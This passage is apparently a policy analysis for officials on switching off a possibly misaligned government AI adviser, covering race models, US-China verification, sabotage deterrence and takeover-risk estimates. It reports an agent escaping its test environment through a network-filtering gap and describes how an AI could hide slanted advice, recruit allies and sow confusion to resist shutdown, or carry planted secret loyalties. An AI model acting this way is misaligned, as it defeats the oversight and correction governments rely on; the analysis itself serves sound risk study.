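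The evidence is weak. The study has only 80 observations, and the main result is significant only at the 10% level. A second method gave a somewhat clearer result, but it could use only six of the countries. The index measures online services rather than officials' use of AI, and the incidents are not limited to government systems. Niu found no clear link between the index and the number of incidents per head. He acknowledges that he cannot tell from the data whether a government prevents failures or keeps them out of public view.

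One of his examples, Australia's Robodebt scheme, is closer to the ministry's problem. An automated system raised debts against welfare recipients. The government presumed the debts were correct, so recipients had to prove the system wrong, which was very difficult. The harm continued for a long time with little public attention before the scandal led to a Royal Commission. Robodebt had no aims of its own, but officials had put the burden of proof on recipients, and that was enough to keep complaints from reaching ministers with any force.

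### Following a complaint through a department

An official can find out how her department treats warnings by following old complaints about its computer systems from the first email to the final reply. For each complaint, she notes who judged it, whether that person's budget depended on the system, which records the investigators used, whether anyone went back to the original documents, and who drafted the reply. If the department has marked 20 complaints as unfounded but investigated only four, it has evidence of at most four false alarms.

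A department with no complaints to follow can run a test using the planted errors described earlier. When a staff member reports one, the small team that planted it waits before revealing the answer and tracks the report. Because the team knows the complaint is justified, it can check whether the complaint reaches somebody with the power to act, how long that takes, and whether the reply explains the error away. The test should include at least one report from a known critic of the system and one from a known supporter. If the department investigates only the supporter's report, its staff are judging reports by who made them rather than by the evidence.

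## Weighing the pressure from rival nations

Suppose a warning gets through every step of a department's complaints process, and the minister now thinks there is a 25% chance that her adviser is misaligned. A misaligned adviser would do 100 units of harm to her country, and the work lost by doing without it would amount to 5 units, so she decides to switch it off. Her defence staff then remind her that a rival nation will keep its own AI adviser, and they estimate that losing ground to the rival would do another 15 units of harm. The expected harm from keeping the adviser is 25 units and the harm from switching it off is now 20, so switching it off is still justified, but only narrowly.

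The minister's staff also point out that the rival's adviser may be misaligned. If it causes a disaster that crosses borders, switching off her own adviser won't have prevented it. She also has a personal reason to hesitate, because everyone will know who switched off the AI if the rival pulls ahead, while people may never trace a bad decision to slanted advice.

### A race that rewards carelessness

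*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition reduces caution. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

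A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking more risk. If μ is large, the strong team is usually too far ahead for this to work.

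Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the equilibrium, where no team would do better by changing its own safety level. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams settles on

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

If everybody knows every team's capability, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second-place team, Δ. The leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it were any more careful, the second team would have reason to drop enough precautions to overtake it. Between bitter enemies (*e* = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster, and one with an advantage of 0.2 runs an 80% risk. A leader with an advantage of 1 or more can be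 completely safe, because its rivals could not catch up even by abandoning every precaution.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Information raises the danger because it helps teams judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows nothing about where it stands expects that a small cut in safety will rarely change who wins. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it has less to lose by gambling. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to gamble to stay ahead.

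The abstract's claim that the danger increases the more the teams know is slightly too strong. In the last row of the table, where enmity is lower and capability matters less, two teams that can see each other's capabilities are safer than two that know only their own. But in this model, teams are never in more danger when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's than when they know one or both. An intelligence agency that accurately reports that a rival is two weeks behind could therefore make its own government more reckless.

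The model describes a race with a finish line, in which only the winner's AI can do harm. A minister deciding whether to switch off an adviser faces a different situation, because both countries already have working systems and either system could cause a disaster.

### Two governments and two advisers

Suppose two rival countries each have an AI adviser, and each adviser would independently cause a catastrophe with probability *p*. A catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each country, whichever adviser caused it. A country that switched off its adviser while its rival did not would lose 20 units, mostly from falling behind its rival.

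If both governments keep their advisers, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, or 2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>. If one government switches off, a chance of *p* remains. Switching off alone therefore lowers the chance by *p*(1 − *p*), and it pays when

100*p*(1 − *p*) > 20.

Switching off is the better choice when *p* is between about 28% and 72%. If the rival had no adviser, the rule for a single nation would apply, and any suspicion above 20% would justify switching off. A minister with a 25% suspicion would then remove her adviser, but because the rival has one too, she gains only 18.75 by switching off and does better to keep it.

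The upper limit is more surprising. At *p* = 80%, switching off alone cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 96% to 80%, because the rival's AI would probably cause one anyway. The minister would give up 20 for a benefit worth 16. When the risk is this high, removing just one system achieves less the more dangerous she thinks they all are.

However, this limit depends on the lost position still mattering after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe meant that AI systems had taken control from every government, nobody would care which country had been ahead. The minister would then lose the 20 only if no catastrophe happened, and the condition would become

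100*p*(1 − *p*) > 20(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 20%, with no upper limit. An official who argues that it is too late to stop alone is therefore assuming a disaster that leaves the countries still competing afterwards. The limit also disappears if each adviser can harm only its own country, as one that slanted budgets and appointments might.

The value of switching off also depends on how safe the minister thinks the rival's adviser is. If she thinks it would cause a catastrophe with probability *q*, switching off her own adviser is worth 100*p*(1 − *q*). With *p* at 25%, that is about 24 if *q* is 5% but only 10 if *q* is 60%. Believing that the rival's AI is less safe is therefore a reason not to stop alone, but it is also a reason for both countries to stop together.

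A joint shutdown is worthwhile at a much lower *p*, because it removes both risks and neither side falls behind. Each government loses only the 5 in useful work, so it benefits overall if 100(2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>) is more than 5, which holds for any *p* above about 2.5%. At *p* = 10%, each government would lose 5 for a benefit of 19 if they acted together, compared with losing 20 for a benefit of 9 if it acted alone.

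But each government might then be tempted to cheat. If one secretly kept its adviser after its rival had switched off, it would avoid losing 5 in work and gain 15 in position, but take on an extra expected loss of 100*p*. Cheating is therefore the better choice for that government if *p* is below 20%.

| Chance that each adviser causes a catastrophe | Best course for each government |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Keep the adviser |
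| 2.5% to 20% | Agree to a joint shutdown, though each would gain by cheating on it |
| 20% to 28% | Switch off if the rival does |
| 28% to 72% | Switch off whatever the rival does |
| Above 72% | Switch off if the rival does |

Two governments that both put the chance at 10% would need a way to inspect each other. At 25%, they would only need to convince each other that they would stop, because neither would want to restart once both had stopped.

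The assumption that the two advisers fail independently is doubtful. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a memo in which the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Distilling a model means training a cheaper one to reproduce what it does, and the copy might inherit some of the original's flaws. Suppose *p* is 40% and the rival's adviser would cause a catastrophe in three-quarters of the cases where the minister's own would. Switching off alone would then be worth 10 instead of 24, and she would keep her adviser.

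### How far behind China is

The best models that Chinese companies had released by December 2026 were some months behind the best American ones. This gap is a rough measure of the race, because leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. It is an even rougher measure of what a government would lose by switching off an adviser, which depends partly on how much Chinese officials rely on AI advice. There is very little public information about that.

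The two sides describe the gap differently. In September President Trump said that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Two months earlier, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators had said that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, a different measure from model capability. Both sides were speaking to an audience, so their statements may not match what their intelligence agencies report.

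In the racing model, a large lead gives the leader room to be careful. Teams in the model want only to finish first and gain nothing from a wider margin. But Trump treated the American lead as something to protect by going faster, and NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on national security, lists advantage over rivals as an aim. If a government values the margin itself, learning that it has a large lead will not make it more cautious.

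*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that American companies often cite China as the reason they can't stop, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. In most versions of the racing model, extra teams make a disaster more likely. But a government can order all of its own companies to slow down at once, which it can't do with foreign states. An official who is told that the race leaves no choice should therefore ask which competitor the speaker means.

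### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a search task got out of its test environment. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) explains that the agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. On 25 September the company announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

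Not all of OpenAI's competitors paused when it did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, after an earlier OpenAI pause in August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic did freeze part of its training after its own models escaped from tests, according to 北京商报. These accounts do not mention any Chinese developer pausing.

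OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop while others continue, so competition does not make every halt impossible. But OpenAI resumed six days after announcing the pause, and eleven days after the agent's escape. Even if the halt began on the day of the escape, a company six months ahead of its nearest competitor would have lost only about 6% of its lead, which it might hardly notice. A government that gave up its adviser for two years would be taking a very different risk.

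OpenAI also stopped building new models, but ChatGPT and the service for business customers ran as usual, so nobody outside the company had to work without AI. If a government switched off its adviser, the officials who use it would feel the loss immediately. They might not know when they would get a replacement they trusted, whereas OpenAI could restart once it had fixed a fault in its network.

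The cause was also much clearer than it would be if an AI adviser were giving slanted advice. Even so, the pause may have been too short. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

OpenAI itself does not present pausing alone as a lasting answer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which the company says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI wants rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed limits. Having just paused, the company has an obvious interest in seeing its competitors held back too, but the two-nation calculation supports the same conclusion. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay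 spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had already said that humans would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge.

### Whether China would stop too

A joint shutdown would appeal to Chinese leaders only if they also feared losing control of AI, or at least wanted the Americans to slow down. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), President Xi Jinping said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Xi may have said this because he fears misaligned AI, because he wants to keep a powerful industry under the Communist Party's control, or both.

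Past talks leave it unclear how seriously China takes the risks of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes earlier talks in which China seemed to treat AI mainly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks, while the American side treated the talks more as a way to manage AI's risks. If China still sees AI this way, it might readily sign an agreement but do little to carry it out. But Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, who were not representing the US government, discussed loss of control with Chinese counterparts in the spring and then called for the two countries to work together on it in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026).

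At their September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' promises produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. A minister who had just switched off her AI adviser could still use the incident channel to tell the rival government why, but she could not use it to check whether the rival had done the same.

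### Checking that a rival has switched off

Most work on verification concerns the training of new models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training. They make verification a key part of it because the two sides do not trust each other. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which would give inspectors something large to look for. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

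An adviser is much easier to hide than a training project, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Suppose a country had ten million AI chips and inspectors could account for all but 1.5% of them. The missing 150,000 might be too few to keep up in a race to train better models, but an adviser for a cabinet and its staff could probably run on a few hundred. It would also run on secret government networks, which no country is likely to open to foreign inspectors.

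Two governments could therefore verify a joint halt to training much more easily than a joint withdrawal of advisers. In the two-nation example, the difficulty of verifying a withdrawal is a serious problem if *p* is between 2.5% and 20%, because each side would then gain by cheating. A halt to training would still partly help. If neither country's AI was improving, a government that switched off its adviser would at least not fall further behind every month.

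### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a way to reduce what a rival can gain by racing. The scheme is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack that degrades a training run to a physical attack on a data centre. Each state knows this and so holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them.

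If deterrence worked, a government that switched off its adviser would have less to fear from a rival that carried on. Suppose deterrence reduced the loss of ground from 15 to 5, bringing the total loss from switching off alone to 10. Switching off alone would then be worthwhile for any *p* between about 11% and 89%, so the minister with a 25% suspicion could go ahead.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues list preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical problem, but they say setting the thresholds and watching rival projects have no clean solution. AI advisers make this harder. A ministry that adopts an adviser office by office never makes a sudden bid that a rival could detect. Sabotaging the next training run would also leave the existing adviser in place.

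The historical examples are not very encouraging either. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but states have usually declined to carry out such threats, so the threat of attack may not deter anyone. A state that attacked because of a mistaken report could also start a war over a harmless project.

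A government that expected sabotage would also have a reason to copy its AI systems to many hidden sites. That would protect them from the rival but make them harder for the government itself to find and switch off.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to regulate AI together. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040.

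*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power demands of large data centres, and the planners estimate that this could find 98.5% of them. The new and traced chips would all go into data centres that both countries could audit. Companies would keep training and selling models there, under a limit on capability that both governments would raise together. The planners calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

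China would have a reason to sign because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. America's lead also makes the deal harder to sell in Washington, where the president says he wants to stay ahead. The plan avoids this problem by assuming that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would.

The deal would also show each country how far the other had got. In the racing model, this knowledge often leads bitter rivals to take more risks, but that result applies to teams that cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could escape the equilibrium by coordinating, though secrecy makes it harder to build the trust they would need. Shared information is therefore most dangerous if the agreement collapses after inspections begin, because each side would then know how close the race was.

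Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that arms control agreements can collapse. Russia and the United States kept their nuclear treaties going for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, addresses this risk by making progress reversible. Its proposals include letting each country hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, and building those data centres in third countries, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. A foreign government might then be able to shut down an AI system that its owners were unwilling to switch off, which would give a defence ministry that relied on the system good reason to refuse such an arrangement.

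The main practical objection is that the monitoring technology is one to two years from being ready, while *The scramble* argues that governments will probably have to make such a deal in a hurry, with whatever tools they have. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for keeping the talks to a modest exchange of technical practice and leaving out export controls. Plan A could not work on those terms, since its first step is joint control of chips. A smaller exchange would be easier to start, but it would do little to change how much a government would lose by switching off its AI adviser alone.

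The plan could also leave governments exposed to misaligned advisers. In the 2030s, voters and politicians would rely on AI forecasters to tell them which policies would work, and the planners hope that this advice would create the political will for difficult reforms. They accept that these systems might not be fully aligned. Their main protection is to keep the systems inside guarded data centres, but an adviser could still influence a government from there through its advice. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the adviser did and might catch a bias towards one country or supplier, but they would be less likely to report a bias that they all shared.

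## Estimating how likely the whole sequence is

An official can estimate how likely the whole sequence is by multiplying her estimates of the chance of each of the five conditions. If each has a 50% chance, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance.

Multiplying the estimates is right only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For example, an AI with hidden aims might work hard to gain reach and trust. If meeting the first condition raised the probability of each of the other four to 80%, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 20%.

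The official could easily miss this if she asked a different specialist about each condition. Suppose each of the other four conditions has an 80% chance if the AI has hidden aims and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each then has a 50% chance overall, so all five specialists would answer 50%. The official would multiply their answers and get 3%, when the right figure was 20%. Multiplying can also give too high a figure. If an AI with hidden aims slipped up often enough to make officials wary of it, and this cut the chance of each of the other conditions to 40%, the right figure would be about 1%.

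The result also depends on how finely she divides the claim. If she split deference into three steps (officials read the advice, don't check it, and follow it) and gave each step 50%, she would have seven conditions and an estimate of 0.8%, even though nothing about the AI or the government had changed. Answering 50% seven times implies great confidence that the sequence won't happen, although each answer seems modest by itself.

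The table applies the method to one government over ten years. Each percentage is an illustrative judgement that assumes the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Evidence so far | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims, pursued by advising | Tests have found deception for short-term ends but no long-term plan | 2% | 30% |
| Reach into large decisions | Summaries are routine, but nobody has documented AI advice on a leader's largest choices | 50% | 95% |
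| Deference | Officers often judge for themselves when they can see the facts, but nobody has tested whole briefings | 40% | 90% |
| Slant that works unnoticed | Rare decisions can hide a slant for decades, but matched cases might reveal it | 20% | 80% |
| Switching off costs too much | The Pentagon replaced one model in seven months but never tried working without AI | 10% | 70% |
| All five | | 0.008% | 14% |

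The estimate ranges from about 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 7, which is too wide to settle any argument about likelihood. The calculation is more useful for locating the disagreement. The high figure for hidden aims is 15 times the low one, while reach and deference together account for a factor of only about four, so better evidence about hidden aims would narrow the range most. But officials can do more about the last condition. Cutting its probability from 70% to 10% would reduce the high estimate from 14% to 2%, even if nobody learned what the AI's aims were.

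### Carlsmith's estimate and its critics

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He broke the argument into six steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the danger far greater, gave his own figures for the same steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

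| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
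| The loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith didn't put much weight on his own number. Using low and high inputs gave him answers from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He also had two doubts that no single step captured. The whole picture seemed to him very specific, and such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. He had also heard it mostly from friends and colleagues who were heavily selected for being worried about AI. Both doubts apply to the adviser claim, which is more specific than Carlsmith's argument and comes from some of the same circles.

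Soares objected to multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, because people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each step something near 50%. Six steps then produce about 1.5% and three steps 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares himself got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from the six steps, and he took the difference as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

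He also argued that after two surprising steps have come true, the later ones should look much more likely, because whatever caused the first two is probably still at work. Carlsmith largely agreed, but replied that some arguments do need several separate things to happen. For example, nobody should raise their estimate of the chance of winning the lottery and then getting struck by lightning just because the prediction has many parts. He thought that if one underlying cause links the steps, the argument should name it as a separate step.

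The most likely common cause of the steps in the adviser claim is the AI's capability. A more capable AI would be more useful to more offices, harder to check and harder to replace. An official could therefore estimate the probability of the whole sequence twice, once assuming that AI advisers clearly outperform her best staff and once assuming that they don't, and then average the two estimates, weighted by how likely each case is.

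Soares's last objection is that survival may also need several things to go right. If 20 governments each independently faced a 3% chance of the sequence, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be about 46%. The risks are probably far from independent, since many governments would buy the same few models. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 3%, but a failure would affect all of them at once.

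Multiplying can also give a false impression of how much the evidence supports. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate a probability. They warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest, and that a single formula hides differences between mechanisms. Pentagon staff's resistance to losing Claude, for instance, is evidence only about how hard it is to switch an AI off. A reader alarmed by it would have reason to raise the last row of the ten-year estimate, but not the first.

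### Takeover within a few years

The AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano both regard an AI takeover as a serious near-term risk. Christiano's 2019 essay described AI systems that seek influence and gain it by being useful. In September 2026, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Christiano wrote at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

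In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do now. A president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, and hoped governments would slow development down.

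A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. That doesn't conflict with even odds over three years, which average about 21% a year, because the even odds assume nobody slows down, while the 10% allows for the possibility that somebody will.

His case rests on how fast AI could advance. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping it under control. Even if companies noticed the danger, they might find it painful to stop, because rivals could steal a model that its developer was holding back. He wants companies to stop working on better algorithms immediately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

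Christiano and the AI Futures Project differ most from sceptics over the first of the five conditions, that the AI has hidden aims. Christiano also describes how an AI could make the last condition worse. It could recruit human allies and, when a government tried to shut it down, create so much confusion that ordinary people could not tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame (Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). An adviser already trusted by several ministries would have potential allies in each.

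Christiano's 10% covers every route to a takeover, so it is not an estimate of the adviser claim. Slanted advice could also do most of the damage described in that claim without a takeover, just by distorting a government's policies. His timetable also leaves little time for trust to build up, and an AI that could overpower a government within 12 months would not need ten years of good briefings. It might still benefit from the trust that earlier models had earned, because an office that has stopped checking its adviser will probably not start again when the supplier installs a new version.

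Philosophers have questioned the general argument that AI would seek power, which holds that agents with a wide variety of goals would want power because it helps with nearly all of them. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove versions of this argument, including Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to these proofs. Even a sound theorem about most conceivable goals would not establish which goals training produces, because training doesn't choose goals at random. Catching a model pursuing the same hidden aim across many unrelated tasks would be strong evidence against the doubters. A series of much more capable models behaving well in tests they could not recognise as tests would be evidence against Christiano and the AI Futures Project, provided that the same tests caught models with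 deliberately planted aims.

His one-in-three forecast can also be checked, although a miss would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose an official thinks the right figure is equally likely to be one in three or 3%. If a year passes with neither a slowdown nor superintelligence, she should still think there is about a 41% chance that one in three was right, down from 50%.

### Institutions that adopt slowly

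Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a much calmer conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and over a similar number of decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that after a capable model is invented, organisations will likewise need years to find uses for it, write rules and retrain staff. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

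They also distinguish capability from power. An AI gains power only when people give it access and authority, and people can limit both with audits, monitoring and restricted permissions. As AI does more of the work, they expect more human jobs to consist of supervising it. Their argument therefore gives reason to doubt the conditions that depend on government: that the AI influences the largest decisions, that officials defer to it, and that switching it off would do more harm than any government would accept.

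Developments in 2026 support both sides. The Pentagon removed a model that its staff liked, and no documented use involves AI advising a leader on whether to go to war. But the number of Maven users doubled in about nine months, and the Pentagon threatened to review the funding of exercises that didn't use AI. A company that adopts AI too early may face lawsuits and lost customers. A military in wartime has less to restrain it, and its leaders may think adopting too late is the more dangerous mistake.

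Slow adoption also doesn't rule out the adviser claim, which describes a slow process. If ministries took 30 years instead of ten to become dependent, they would have more time to test their advisers and would replace the models many more times. But more of the staff who remember how to do the work unaided would also leave in that time.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI moved opinions further than champion debaters did, are some evidence against the second prediction but don't refute it, since changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's interests. If AI advisers began to beat the best human teams at forecasting wars and elections by a wide margin, the first prediction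 would fail and leaders would have a good reason to defer. The wider argument would be weaker if a head of government's office let AI draft the options for major decisions soon after a capable model appeared, and then cut the staff who used to draft them.

### An AI that doesn't need to advise anyone

Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would win suddenly. He focuses on systems that could wipe out humanity "in an afternoon", perhaps with microscopic machines that spread unnoticed before they attack. He argues that the main obstacle to building such weapons is a lack of good enough thinking. An AI with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and hire people to do the physical work. He also expects abilities to arrive in jumps, since a design that is 90% right may not work at all.

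On this view, the AI would have no reason to pursue its aims by advising, so the second half of the first condition is wrong. Reach, deference, slant and dependence would hardly matter.

Carlsmith doubted that there would be sudden jumps in capability, noting that the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet and engineers took years to build ones that could cross an ocean. He also found it much harder to tell a convincing story of sudden AI victory without exotic weapons or nearly unlimited hacking ability. An AI that had to rely on persuasion, economic growth or captured conventional weapons would need time and human cooperation, which is roughly what an adviser would have.

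The two also disagreed about whether people would react to a serious accident. Soares pointed to the coronavirus, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would waste it. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling but thought the reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl, were also instructive. He could readily imagine research bans and intense international coordination after an AI disaster that killed millions. In September 2026, OpenAI paused its training after an escape that did very little damage, which suggests more caution than Soares expected, but it resumed within eleven days.

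Soares thinks it unlikely that an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but could not kill everyone. His view would look less plausible if AI incidents grew steadily more serious over several years and people contained each one. The July break-in at Hugging Face would be an early, minor incident in such a series.

An official can judge how much the adviser claim matters without settling this dispute. The claim applies during the period when AI is good enough for governments to depend on but not strong enough to defeat them. Safeguards on advisers will make little difference if that period lasts six months, but they may matter a great deal if it lasts 20 years.

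### Losing control without hidden aims

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if every AI system did what its developers wanted. In their account, states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to their populations. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, many more governments could end up in that position.

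Politicians would still appear to decide, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant. Officials who tried to review the AI's reasoning might need more AI to understand it. No country could easily opt out, because one that relied on humans for this work would fall behind the others.

Their argument removes hidden aims and unnoticed slant from the list of conditions. Only reach, deference and a high switching-off cost remain, and at 50% each, the probability of the whole sequence is 12.5% instead of 3%. On those figures, three-quarters of the cases in which a government became unable to give up its adviser would involve no plot by the AI, and an official who investigated only the adviser's honesty would miss them. The harm would differ in these cases because an honest adviser would not push policy towards its own aims, but the government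 would still lose much of its ability to change course if it later disagreed with the advice.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people. People may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They would have to lose all three before the disempowerment became permanent. Governments have handed work to contractors and later taken it back, sometimes at great expense.

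The best evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be a government that had relied on AI for years, then returned an important function to humans because voters asked, and lost little by doing so. The argument would become much stronger if several governments tried this and each gave up because the losses were too great.

### People who control the AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about the people in charge. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to take part. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could also have models built with a secret loyalty, or keep the most powerful ones for a few insiders.

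A secretly loyal adviser would behave much like a misaligned one, but the first condition changes because somebody would have intended the hidden aim. Secret loyalty also weakens the objection that governments replace models too often for a long-term plan to work. In the Forethought account, a chief executive orders one generation of AI to make the next one loyal, and so on until a loyal system reaches the military.

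The danger exists whether or not researchers solve alignment. If they succeed, a few people could align an AI to themselves. If they fail without knowing it, plotters might stage a coup with a system that later turned on them.

One objection is that conspirators need accomplices, who tend to reveal secrets. Engineers who planted a secret loyalty in a model would have to hide it from colleagues, auditors and rival officials. Davidson and his co-authors answer that AI may replace those engineers too, but they acknowledge that all three of their routes need AI far more advanced than the models of 2025. The argument would be much weaker if auditors could reliably identify the models with a planted loyalty without being told which ones had it. It would also be weaker if armies kept enough human soldiers that any leader would still need their consent.

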